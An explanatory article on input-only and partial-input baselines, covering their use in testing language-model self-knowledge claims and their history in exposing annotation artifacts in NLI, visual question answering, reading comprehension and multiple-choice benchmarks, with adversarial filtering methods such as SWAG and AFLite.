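# Input-only baselines as a control for claims of model self-knowledge

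## What the control is and what a claim of self-knowledge asserts

An input-only baseline is a control for experiments on what language models know about themselves. In these experiments, researchers ask a model about itself, for instance whether it will solve a problem correctly, and compare its reply with what it then does. For the control, they also train a simple predictor that receives the same prompts but has no access to the model's internal states or replies. The predictor's score shows how much of the model's success at predicting its own behavior the prompts alone could explain.

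Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and refuses half of them. In separate conversations, researchers show it each request and ask, "Would you refuse this request?" Its answers, called self-reports, are right for 900 requests, or 90%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to have some knowledge of its own dispositions. Someone then trains a classifier on a different batch of requests, each labeled with whether the model refused it. The classifier only counts words and never runs the model. It learns that the model tends to refuse requests containing "malware" and answer those containing "recipe". On the 1,000 test requests, it is right for 880, or 88%.

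The model's predictions are still 90% accurate and may still be useful, but that accuracy no longer supports a claim of self-knowledge. Word counts reproduce 38 of the 40 points by which the model beat guessing, and the remaining 2 points, or 20 requests in 1,000, could easily be luck. The model might be counting words, or it might draw on something private that happens to agree with the wording. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because the refused requests look so unlike the others that almost any method would separate them.

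In Gondil (2026), four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, plus paraphrases, and then received the same requests in a fresh context. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* reports no input-only baseline, but it seems to need one because the refusal rate rose sharply with the harm level of the request, from 0.3% at the middle of five levels to 57% at the next one up. If the models answered everything milder and refused everything worse, a rule that used only the harm level would be right about 93% of the time, which is within the range of the models' own scores. This is a rough estimate, and a real classifier would have to guess the harm level from the wording. The models did much worse, between 56% and 79%, on requests that they leaned towards refusing or answering but did not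 treat consistently. This drop would be expected if refusals could be predicted mostly from wording, but it is weak evidence for that because inconsistent behavior is hard to predict by any method.

### What a correct self-report can draw on

A model that correctly predicts its own refusal may be relying on features of the prompt, as the word counter does. It may also be relying on general knowledge of how AI models behave, since its training text contains plenty about chatbots. A well-read person could likewise predict that assistants tend to decline requests for malware. Or the model may have information about itself in particular, for example that it refuses questions about lock-picking that similar models answer. Only a prediction based on this last kind of information shows self-knowledge in the sense that interests most researchers.

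General knowledge is easy to mistake for self-knowledge. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* by asking four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, was high or low. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", and models that had written a "factual" one answered "low", largely regardless of the actual setting. A model judged its own sentences no more accurately than a different model given the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance. The models used their idea of what high-temperature text looks like to judge their own sentences, as they would for anyone's.

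The second model in that comparison is an external observer, a model or classifier that predicts facts about the tested model without access to its internals. The observer has general knowledge that a word counter lacks, so it is a stronger baseline.

Researchers have made four main kinds of self-knowledge claim about language models:

- A model knows whether it will be right, so that its stated confidence separates the questions it will answer correctly from those it will get wrong.
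- A model can predict its own behavior, such as a refusal, before it acts.
- A model can report its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, or at least labels that researchers derive from them.
- A model can notice internal changes, for instance after concept injection, in which researchers add a vector that stands for a concept to its activations and ask whether it notices anything.

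The control is clearly useful against the first of these. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that cues in the questions often inflate scores for predicting a model's errors. The control is much less useful against the last, because the text stays the same while the activations change.

### Hidden states, probes and scores

A model splits its prompt (the text it receives) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a fixed table. This vector is the layer-0 embedding. It is the same for "bank" in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, because the model has not yet combined the word with its neighbors. Each later layer updates every token's vector with information from the text before it. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden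 state. OLMo 3 32B, an open model that Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, has 64 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from such a vector while the model stays fixed. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model can report it. Rubin and colleagues altered the activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in OLMo's training, a probe on the hidden state picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. Unlike later hidden states, layer-0 embeddings reflect none of the model's processing of the prompt, although they come from the model's lookup table. A probe that reads only these embeddings can therefore serve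 as an input-only baseline.

Many of these experiments first have to teach the model the reporting task. In-context learning does this by putting worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on such examples. A fine-tuned model that reports well may have gained a mechanism for that one task, in which case its success is little evidence of what it could do before.

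Accuracy is the simplest score, but it depends on how common each outcome is. If a model answers 90% of requests, a predictor that always predicts an answer scores 90% without detecting any refusals. AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one. A constant predictor gets 0.5, which is chance, and a perfect predictor gets 1. AUROC also ignores the threshold above which a score counts as a predicted refusal, and that threshold can matter a good deal. Using a different measure that also ignores the threshold, Gondil found that Llama 3.1 405B separated its refusals from its answers better than GPT-5.2 did. Llama's accuracy was still lower, 80.0% against 88.9%, because it predicted refusal far too often.

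### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation, for a model's self-reports to count as introspection in the strong sense.

A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer with comparable resources could not obtain. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. A person knows that she is hungry without observing herself, while others have to infer it from her face, her words or a physiological measurement. Singh and colleagues take this condition to mean that cues in the input must not be enough to solve a test given to a language model.

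Researchers differ over what the outside observer can see or do. Aoki and colleagues assume an observer who sees the model's output as well as its input. Song and colleagues go further and require the model's method to be more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of compute or less. They reason that introspection is attractive because it might let people bypass external evaluators, and a report that an evaluator could match doesn't offer that benefit. A 2026 review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

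The other condition, second-order computation, concerns how the model produces its report. A model's first-order states are those it uses to do a task. Second-order computation must represent those states, not just be influenced by them. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that classifies a film review as positive necessarily reads its own hidden states, but nobody calls that introspection. They compare this to programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

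Accurate reports cannot show whether a model represents a change in its internal state or only reacts to it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size could be highly reliable, and no one reading only the prompt could match it, but it would still react to the change without representing it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls this direct route from an altered state to a report "first-order leakage". It reserves "second-order access" for cases where one part of the computation reads or summarizes another, so that the report represents the change.

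An input-only baseline bears only on privileged access. If the baseline matches the model, the score gives no reason to believe in privileged access. Even if the model clearly beats the baseline, whether it uses second-order computation remains open. In the refusal case, a model might beat every word-counting baseline by working out its reply internally and then checking whether that reply is a refusal. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation would satisfy their first condition, but it involves no second-order computation.

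Comșa and Shanahan, whose temperature experiment Song and colleagues were answering, proposed a less demanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection. It requires that the model describe an internal state accurately and that a causal process link that state to the report. Song and colleagues object with the case of a sleeper whose temperature an experimenter takes. On waking, the sleeper reads the thermometer and correctly says that she has a fever. The lightweight definition would count this as introspection, though anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a stricter functional definition from the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey. Among other things, the report must change when the internal state changes, and it must arise from a representation of that state. Some philosophers hold that people know their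 own minds through the same kind of inference that they apply to others.

A baseline that performs as well as the model does not refute a claim of lightweight or inferential introspection, because neither definition requires outsiders to do worse. But it removes the reason to prefer the model's self-report to an outsider's guess, and anyone who hopes to use self-reports for oversight needs that reason.

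### The same control on people

Psychologists used outside observers to check human self-reports decades before language models. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people who explain their own judgments often apply common theories about what causes what, while believing they are introspecting. In one experiment, participants read a job applicant's file and judged how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and asked participants how each detail had affected each judgment. Observers who never saw the file answered the same questions from a one-line description of each detail.

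Participants and observers gave nearly the same answers, with correlations between .77 and .99 depending on the judgment. For intelligence, participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects of the details, which taken alone looks like excellent self-insight, but the observers' reports correlated .98. For liking, the participants' correlation was −.31, and observers were about as far off. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers given a general description of the situation. An input-only baseline applies the same standard, with a classifier in place of the observers.

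Memory research offers a closer parallel to the claim that a model knows whether it will be right. People studying word pairs can predict moderately well which ones they will later recall. One explanation is that they directly sense the strength of the memory. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that they instead infer it from cues. Some cues lie in the material, such as how closely the two words are related, and others in the conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. A third group is internal, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. Anyone can use the cues in the material, and Koriat notes that one person's predictions are moderately good at forecasting what another person will recall, possibly because the same items are hard for everyone. The internal cues are private, so an observer with only the word list would miss them, but a person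 who uses them is still inferring the memory's strength rather than sensing it directly.

People can also pass the test. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or between films, each with nine attributes, and then state how much weight they had given to each attribute. Observers earned money for estimating the weights accurately and saw all of a participant's choices, which gave them far more information than the 1977 observers had. Participants' reports still explained more of the variation in the weights behind their choices than observers' estimates did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. Observers who were demographically similar to the participant had no advantage, which makes it less likely that participants were applying a good theory of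 people like themselves.

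## Test items that could be answered from part of the text

Machine-learning researchers first used this kind of control on tests of reading and image understanding. An item in such a test usually has several parts, such as a passage and a question about it, and a system should need all of them to answer. A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only some of the parts. If it scores well, a high score from a system that receives every part doesn't show that the system used the parts the baseline lacked. An input-only baseline receives all of the text but has no access to the tested model.

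Some of the best-known results concern natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it leaves the matter open. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) pairs the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool" with three premises. The label is entailment after "Two boys are swimming in the pool" and neutral after "Two girls are playing basketball". It is contradiction after "Two women are swimming in the pool", assuming that both sentences describe the same swimmers. Since the same hypothesis can take any of the three labels, it should be impossible to work out the label without the premise.

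### What the hypothesis gives away

In 2018, three groups reported classifiers that answered test items from only part of the text. All three used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000 training pairs. Its labels are almost equally common, so the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common label, is right on 34.3% of the test pairs.

Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence for a label, and got 63.3% from the hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues got 67.0% in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighboring words. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues gave only the hypothesis to a neural network built for the full task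 and got 69.0%. The network scored only slightly higher than the simpler word-based methods, which suggests that most of the clues to the label are in the choice of words.

Other datasets had the same problem as SNLI. On MultiNLI, a later collection that adds fiction, letters and telephone speech, Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored 53.9% on kinds of text it had seen in training and 52.3% on kinds it had not, against baselines of about 35%. Without the premise, Poliak and colleagues' model clearly beat the majority-class baseline on six of ten datasets. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that used the premise had scored 80.6%. It gained nothing on the other four, which were also the smallest, with roughly 10,000 examples or fewer each. Those datasets may have contained cues but too few examples for the network to learn them.

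These scores show that the cues exist, but a system trained on complete pairs might still not use them. To test this, Tsuchiya trained two neural networks on complete pairs and then replaced every word of the test premises with a placeholder. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.1% for one network and from 81.4% to 48.6% for the other, still well above the one-third expected by chance. The networks beat chance only on pairs that Naive Bayes had also labeled correctly, where they scored 66.0% and 56.7%. On the remaining pairs, both scored about 34%. The networks had apparently learned to predict labels from the hypothesis, even though they were trained with the premises.

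### How writers leave cues

Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker saw a photo caption and was asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true.

One caption was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." To write a true sentence, the worker left out detail, which is the safest method: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." To write one that might be true, the worker added a motive that a caption like this could not confirm: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." To write a false one, the worker only needed to add a negation: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

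Each sentence answers the request well. But many other workers used the same approaches, so a classifier can learn that "at least" goes with entailment, a stated purpose with neutral, and a negation with contradiction. It could then label all three sentences correctly without seeing the caption. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, which come from the way people made the dataset and let a classifier guess labels without doing the task.

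They found many more such clues by counting words. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment, because workers replaced dogs, guitars and beaches with broader terms. Modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" point to neutral, because they add plausible details that can't be inferred from the caption. "Nobody" and "never" point to contradiction, and so does "cat", probably because so many of the original photos show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors" and gave the neutral version a purpose, "to catch a stick".

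Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word gives away a label by dividing the number of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label by the number that contain the word at all:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Of the 108 hypotheses containing "sleeping", 88% were contradictions, compared with about 33% if there were no bias. Most of the captions describe people doing something, so saying that they are sleeping is an easy way to contradict the caption. All 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions.

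The classifier reaches 67% by combining many weak cues, since even the most telling words are fairly rare. Some of the cues don't concern vocabulary, such as length. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long, with a median of 9 tokens (counting both words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have produced true sentences by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with only 0.2% of the others.

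Programs that generate test items can also introduce cues. In one of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, a program had swapped single words for supposed paraphrases, and poor swaps produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations." Bad grammar was therefore a sign that the premise did not entail the hypothesis. In a sample of hypotheses that their network had labeled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others. In another dataset, the network labeled the claim that experts were sentient as entailed and the claim that a campaign was sentient as not entailed. Poliak and colleagues classed this separately because the network was relying on a fact about the world rather than a quirk of the data.

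Tsuchiya suspected that hand-written hypotheses were the main cause, and compared SNLI with a corpus called SICK to support this. Both corpora start from the same collection of photo captions, but SICK's sentences were generated with rules. On SICK, naive Bayes scored 56.7%, the same as always answering "neutral". The comparison is suggestive but confounded by size, since SICK had 4,500 training pairs and SNLI had more than a hundred times as many.

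Using sentences that workers did not write does not solve the problem either. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used programs to pair existing or machine-translated sentences, and paid workers only to label the pairs. This produced about twice as many pairs for the same money, but models trained on them generalized no better. Word overlap between the two sentences also became a much stronger cue to the label. A hypothesis-only baseline would miss that cue, because measuring overlap requires both sentences.

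### Visual questions, passages and stories

Researchers had seen the same thing earlier in visual question answering, where a system answers questions about a picture. *VQA* (2015) introduced a large dataset of such questions. Its best system got 57.8% of the open-ended questions right, and a version without the pictures got 50.4%. People got 40.8% right without the pictures and 83.3% with them. The paper took the drop in human scores as proof that the task requires visual understanding.

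But the question-only system beat those people by almost 10 points. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) found a similar gap on another dataset, DAQUAR, where people without the pictures got 7.9% right and a question-only system got 17.2%. With the pictures, the best system got 19.4%. The people could use common sense, but the systems had also trained on thousands of answers and learned which ones were typical of the dataset. Human observers like Nisbett and Wilson's would have missed more than half of what could be predicted from the questions here. A baseline has to train on the same kind of data as the test to find such cues.

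*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes some of the regularities in the 2015 dataset. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" is the right answer to 39% of those that start with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87% without reading the rest of the question. This happened because the question writers were looking at the picture as they wrote, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one.

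Reading comprehension tests have two parts that can be withheld, the passage and the question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tried withholding each on five well-known tests. They kept each system's design but randomized either the questions or the passages in the data. The results varied greatly between tests.

- bAbI is a set of 20 artificial tasks that a program builds from templates. On 14 of them, the system got more than half the questions right from the passage alone. On one task it scored 60% without the real questions and 39% with them.
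- In the Children's Book Test, the system reads 20 sentences and fills a gap in the next one. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, a system without the passage did slightly better than the same system with it. For names, a stronger system fell from 74.9% to 50.6%.
- Who-did-What asks for a missing person's name in a news story. The system scored 67.0% normally and 52.2% without the real question, possibly because it had memorized facts about the people.
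- CNN is also a test on news stories, but its makers replaced every name with a code. The full system scored 77.8%, and no partial version did better than 38.3%.
- In SQuAD, the system must pick out a stretch of the passage as its answer. On a scale that gives credit for partly correct answers, the system fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage.

SQuAD and CNN look much better designed, though SQuAD's score of 4.0 partly reflects its format, since a system can hardly copy an answer from a passage it doesn't have. A high question-only score doesn't always mean a dataset is bad. In the Children's Book Test, an English speaker can often guess a missing preposition from the rest of the sentence. This makes the test a poor measure of whether a system uses the story, but guessing the word still takes some knowledge of English.

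The Story Cloze Test shows how hard it is to keep cues out of test items. A system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses why he did it. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected." As precautions, the test's makers had the same person write both endings for each story and required each ending to sound sensible on its own. Nine simple baselines scored close to chance.

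*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless reported 72.4% accuracy from the endings alone, where chance is 50%. This was 2.3 points below the best published result. The classifier used only features of style, such as sentence length and short sequences of letters. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". The same author apparently writes differently when asked to write something wrong. The nine earlier baselines had missed these differences, so their failure showed little about the test. Feng and colleagues described this danger more generally in 2019.

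Better systems also scored higher when given only the endings. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019), a system based on the language model BERT scored 90.1% with the whole story and 80.6% with only the endings. On a revised version of the test, it scored 82.0% and 69.1%.

### A new reference point

Before these results, papers that introduced a test typically compared systems with chance or with the majority class. Poliak and colleagues argued that on SNLI and MultiNLI the right comparison is a version of the system that sees only the hypothesis. Kaushik and Lipton asked for the same kind of comparison in reading comprehension, both from people who publish datasets and from those who report improvements on them. Researchers claimed that many new systems were better at matching a question to a passage, but without partial-input scores nobody could tell whether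 the systems had only become better at exploiting the passage alone.

The choice of reference point makes a large difference. The last column of the table below is the partial-input system's gain over guessing divided by the full system's gain. For SNLI, this is (67.0 − 34.3) / (86.5 − 34.3), or 63%.

| Test | Part withheld | Guessing | Partial input | Full input | Share of gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
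| SNLI | premise | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 63% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MultiNLI, familiar text | premise | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 44% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| Visual questions | picture | 27.4% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 63% | Goyal and colleagues |
| Children's Book Test, names | passage | 10.0% | 50.6% | 74.9% | 63% | Kaushik and Lipton |
| Story Cloze, first version | story | 50.0% | 80.6% | 90.1% | 76% | *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* |

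Each share is the part of a system's success that provides no evidence either way on whether the system compared premise and hypothesis or relied on shortcuts, meaning cues that let it answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. The share doesn't measure how much the system relied on shortcuts, because the system may well have compared premise and hypothesis on pairs that it could also have guessed.

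Researchers also began to report scores on "hard" subsets, which contain only the items that a partial-input classifier gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three leading systems and found that the best one fell from 86.5% on all of SNLI to 72.7% on the hard pairs, and from 77.0% to 64.1% on MultiNLI. They concluded that the field had overestimated its success. That seems right, but 72.7% is still far above the score of the hypothesis-only classifier, which is zero on the hard subset by construction. A system that used only the same cues would also score zero, so the leading systems must have been using something else, either the premise or cues that the classifier had missed.

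Later models lose less accuracy when telltale phrases are misleading, but they still lose some. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built a harder subset of SNLI in which every telltale phrase points to a wrong label. One of its hypotheses describes a man with no chest hair who wrangles his way through a toilet seat. In the training data, hypotheses containing "no" are labelled contradiction 83% of the time and those containing "his way" are labelled neutral 82% of the time, but the correct label here is entailment. InferSent, an older system, scored 97.2% when the phrases pointed to the right label and 58.9% when they pointed to a wrong one. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, scored 98.9% and 75.8%.

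Claims about understanding became more modest. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), which introduced the Story Cloze Test, had called it "safe to say" that any system that did well was showing "some level of deeper story understanding". A year later, a classifier that never saw the stories came close to the best score. Some of the corrections came from the datasets' creators. Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, co-wrote Gururangan and colleagues' paper. Two of the creators of the 2015 visual dataset worked with Goyal on the paper that described its flaws. That team warned of an "inflated sense" of what systems could do and published a balanced replacement.

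Kaushik and Lipton worried that the new standard would not last, because conferences might be more likely to accept a paper on a new dataset if it left out unflattering baselines.

### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

The problem also affects tests of large language models, which often use multiple-choice questions. The natural partial-input baseline for these is to show the choices and hide the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) did this with four open models, including LLaMA-2, on three popular benchmarks. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four choices per question. The models had only 5 to 25 examples in the prompt, whereas earlier partial-input classifiers had trained on large sets of labeled examples.

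The same paper tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the benchmarks. To check, the researchers gave the models the question but blanked out the choices, or made all four identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models scored at about the baseline level. Next, the researchers showed the choices one at a time to see whether certain answers looked right on their own. On two of the benchmarks, the models scored lower than when they saw all the choices together, so they were apparently comparing the choices with one another.

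The last explanation was that the models inferred the hidden question from the choices. When the researchers asked them to write a question that fitted the choices and then answer it, accuracy was usually close to the choices-only score. The researchers also examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the correct choice. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the hidden one. Inferring the question accounts for some, but not all, of the choices-only accuracy.

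Researchers now disagree about whether such success is cheating. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat it as a basic defect of the multiple-choice format. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four choices per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten choices, where guessing would give 10%. A language model wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong answers, and the authors suspect that machine-written wrong answers are easier to spot.

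Attempts to fix these tests often failed. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and other researchers had found that picking the odd one out of its four choices often gave the right answer. A version made in response has one right and one wrong choice, but Qwen3-4B still got 83% on it without seeing the questions. Models prompted with only the choices do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on the original. After training, however, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Training also made a big difference on MMLU-Pro, where the same model scored only 23% when prompted. Testing a model only by prompting can therefore greatly understate how well it could answer from the choices alone.

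Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, defend at least some of this behavior. They gave 12 recent models only the choices, and all did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. The authors then read 180 of the reasoning traces that three of the models wrote before answering. Sometimes the models relied on shallow cues, as when one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out choices that were false in themselves ("spiders eat insects, not grass") or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose correctly and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly.

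Reasoning traces may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is fairly weak evidence. In one of the checks the researchers ran, another model could predict the answer from the trace more than 90% of the time. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the items in training, although no guessed question matched the original word for word.

They also show how a trace can help repair an item. One question, hidden from Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

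The two sides partly agree. Balepur and Rudinger's group accepts that models can answer some items from the choices alone because the items are bad, and Chandak and colleagues accept that a model may ignore the shortcuts when it can see the question. They disagree largely about what the tests are for. If a science test should measure knowledge of science, a model that rules out an answer about grass-eating spiders is showing the right ability. But that skill inflates the score if the test should predict how well the model answers people's questions, because people don't supply four choices.

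Chandak and colleagues have good evidence for the second concern. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they compared multiple-choice grades with a check of the model's own written answers. Agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most errors were cases where multiple choice gave undeserved credit. Agreement rose to 0.97 when one model compared another's written answer with a reference solution. Offering choices therefore makes the problems easier, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the question, since it could have used the choices to check its work.

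*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, has three models answer without the question and combines their results by majority vote. Models were much more accurate on items that they could also solve from the choices alone, but their accuracy tended to be slightly lower on items that the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts than on other items. Treating every choices-only success as a shortcut would therefore give the wrong idea of how shortcuts affect scores.

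This dispute is easier to settle for claims of self-knowledge. An inference from the prompt may be legitimate, but an outside observer could make it too, so it isn't evidence of privileged access. An input-only baseline that succeeds through clever inference therefore counts against the claim as much as one that succeeds by counting words.

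## Filtering and balancing test sets to remove shortcuts

Once researchers knew that simple classifiers could answer many test items from only part of the text, they tried to build tests without the cues that made this possible. Two methods became common. In adversarial filtering, researchers train a classifier to find predictable items, then remove or replace them. In balancing, they add items that pair the same cue with a different answer, so the cue no longer helps. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting tests, which are harder, are also better.

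### Replacing wrong answers that are easy to spot

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced adversarial filtering to build a test of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption and the start of the next, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The system chooses among four endings. The right one, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", comes from the real caption. People who write wrong endings leave cues, so the researchers had a language model write them. Machine-written text has a style of its own, however, and they used this procedure to hide it:

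1. The language model generates 1,023 different endings for each caption. Nine of them serve as the current wrong answers.
2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. They run the classifier on the other 20%. A wrong answer counts as easy if the classifier rates the real ending above it.
4. They replace up to two easy answers per question with endings from the pool that the classifier finds more convincing.
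5. They repeat this with new random splits until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four small models that detected style, such as the length of an ending and the words in it. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Paid workers then checked the endings and removed gibberish. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best systems of the time answered less than 60% correctly.

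BERT, a much stronger language model, soon scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why by hiding parts of the questions. BERT scored 86.7% on complete questions, 74.8% on the endings alone, and 60.4% on the endings alone with their words shuffled. Guessing would give 25%. BERT had apparently learned to recognize machine-written text by stylistic differences that the filter's weaker classifiers had missed.

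Using a stronger classifier as the filter did not solve this by itself. When the researchers used BERT to filter endings written by SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. A filter can only choose among the candidates it has, and these all seem to have been recognizable as machine-written. When GPT, a better language model, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. The researchers therefore built a new test of 70,000 questions, HellaSwag, using GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT scored 47.3%.

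The filter also selected some "wrong" endings that were reasonable answers. Before any human checks, people picked the official answer to only 60% of the questions based on video captions. Several rounds of checking, in which workers replaced wrong endings that seemed realistic, raised this to 94%.

### Removing predictable items with AFLite

SWAG's method needs a large supply of replacement answers, which most tests don't have. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, proposed a simpler algorithm called AFLite, which only removes items:

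1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, then discard that part. Use the model to compute an embedding, here a single vector, for each remaining item. The embeddings stay fixed from then on.
2. Split the items at random. Train a linear classifier, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, on one part and test it on the other. Do this for many splits (64 for WinoGrande).
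3. Give each item a predictability score: the number of correct predictions when the item was held out, divided by the number of times it was held out.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round (500 for WinoGrande), but only those that reach a threshold (0.75).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining items. Stop when a round removes fewer than the fixed number, or when too few items are left.

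This invented example uses six inference items, with their premises omitted. Each round holds out every item ten times, uses a threshold of 0.75, and removes at most two items.

| Hypothesis | Label | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is swimming. | contradiction | 1.0 | removed |
| Nobody is at the market. | contradiction | 0.9 | removed |
| Nobody is wearing a hat. | contradiction | 0.8 | 0.3 |
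| The man is holding a tool. | entailment | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The girl is cold. | neutral | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nobody is indoors. | entailment | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In round 1, the classifiers learn to associate "Nobody" with contradiction. Three items reach the threshold, but the procedure removes only the two with the highest scores. "Nobody" now appears once with contradiction and once with entailment, so it no longer helps predict the label, and the hat item's score falls to 0.3. In round 2, no item reaches 0.75, so the procedure stops. Removing all three items at once would have left "Nobody" only in an entailment item, creating a new cue in the opposite direction.

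WinoGrande consists of sentences with an ambiguous reference. In one, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel. Workers wrote the questions in such pairs, called twins. AFLite cut about 47,000 questions to 12,282. It removed one about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting". A system can answer this by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey liked. Filtering by single words would probably miss this pattern, since no word indicates the answer by itself.

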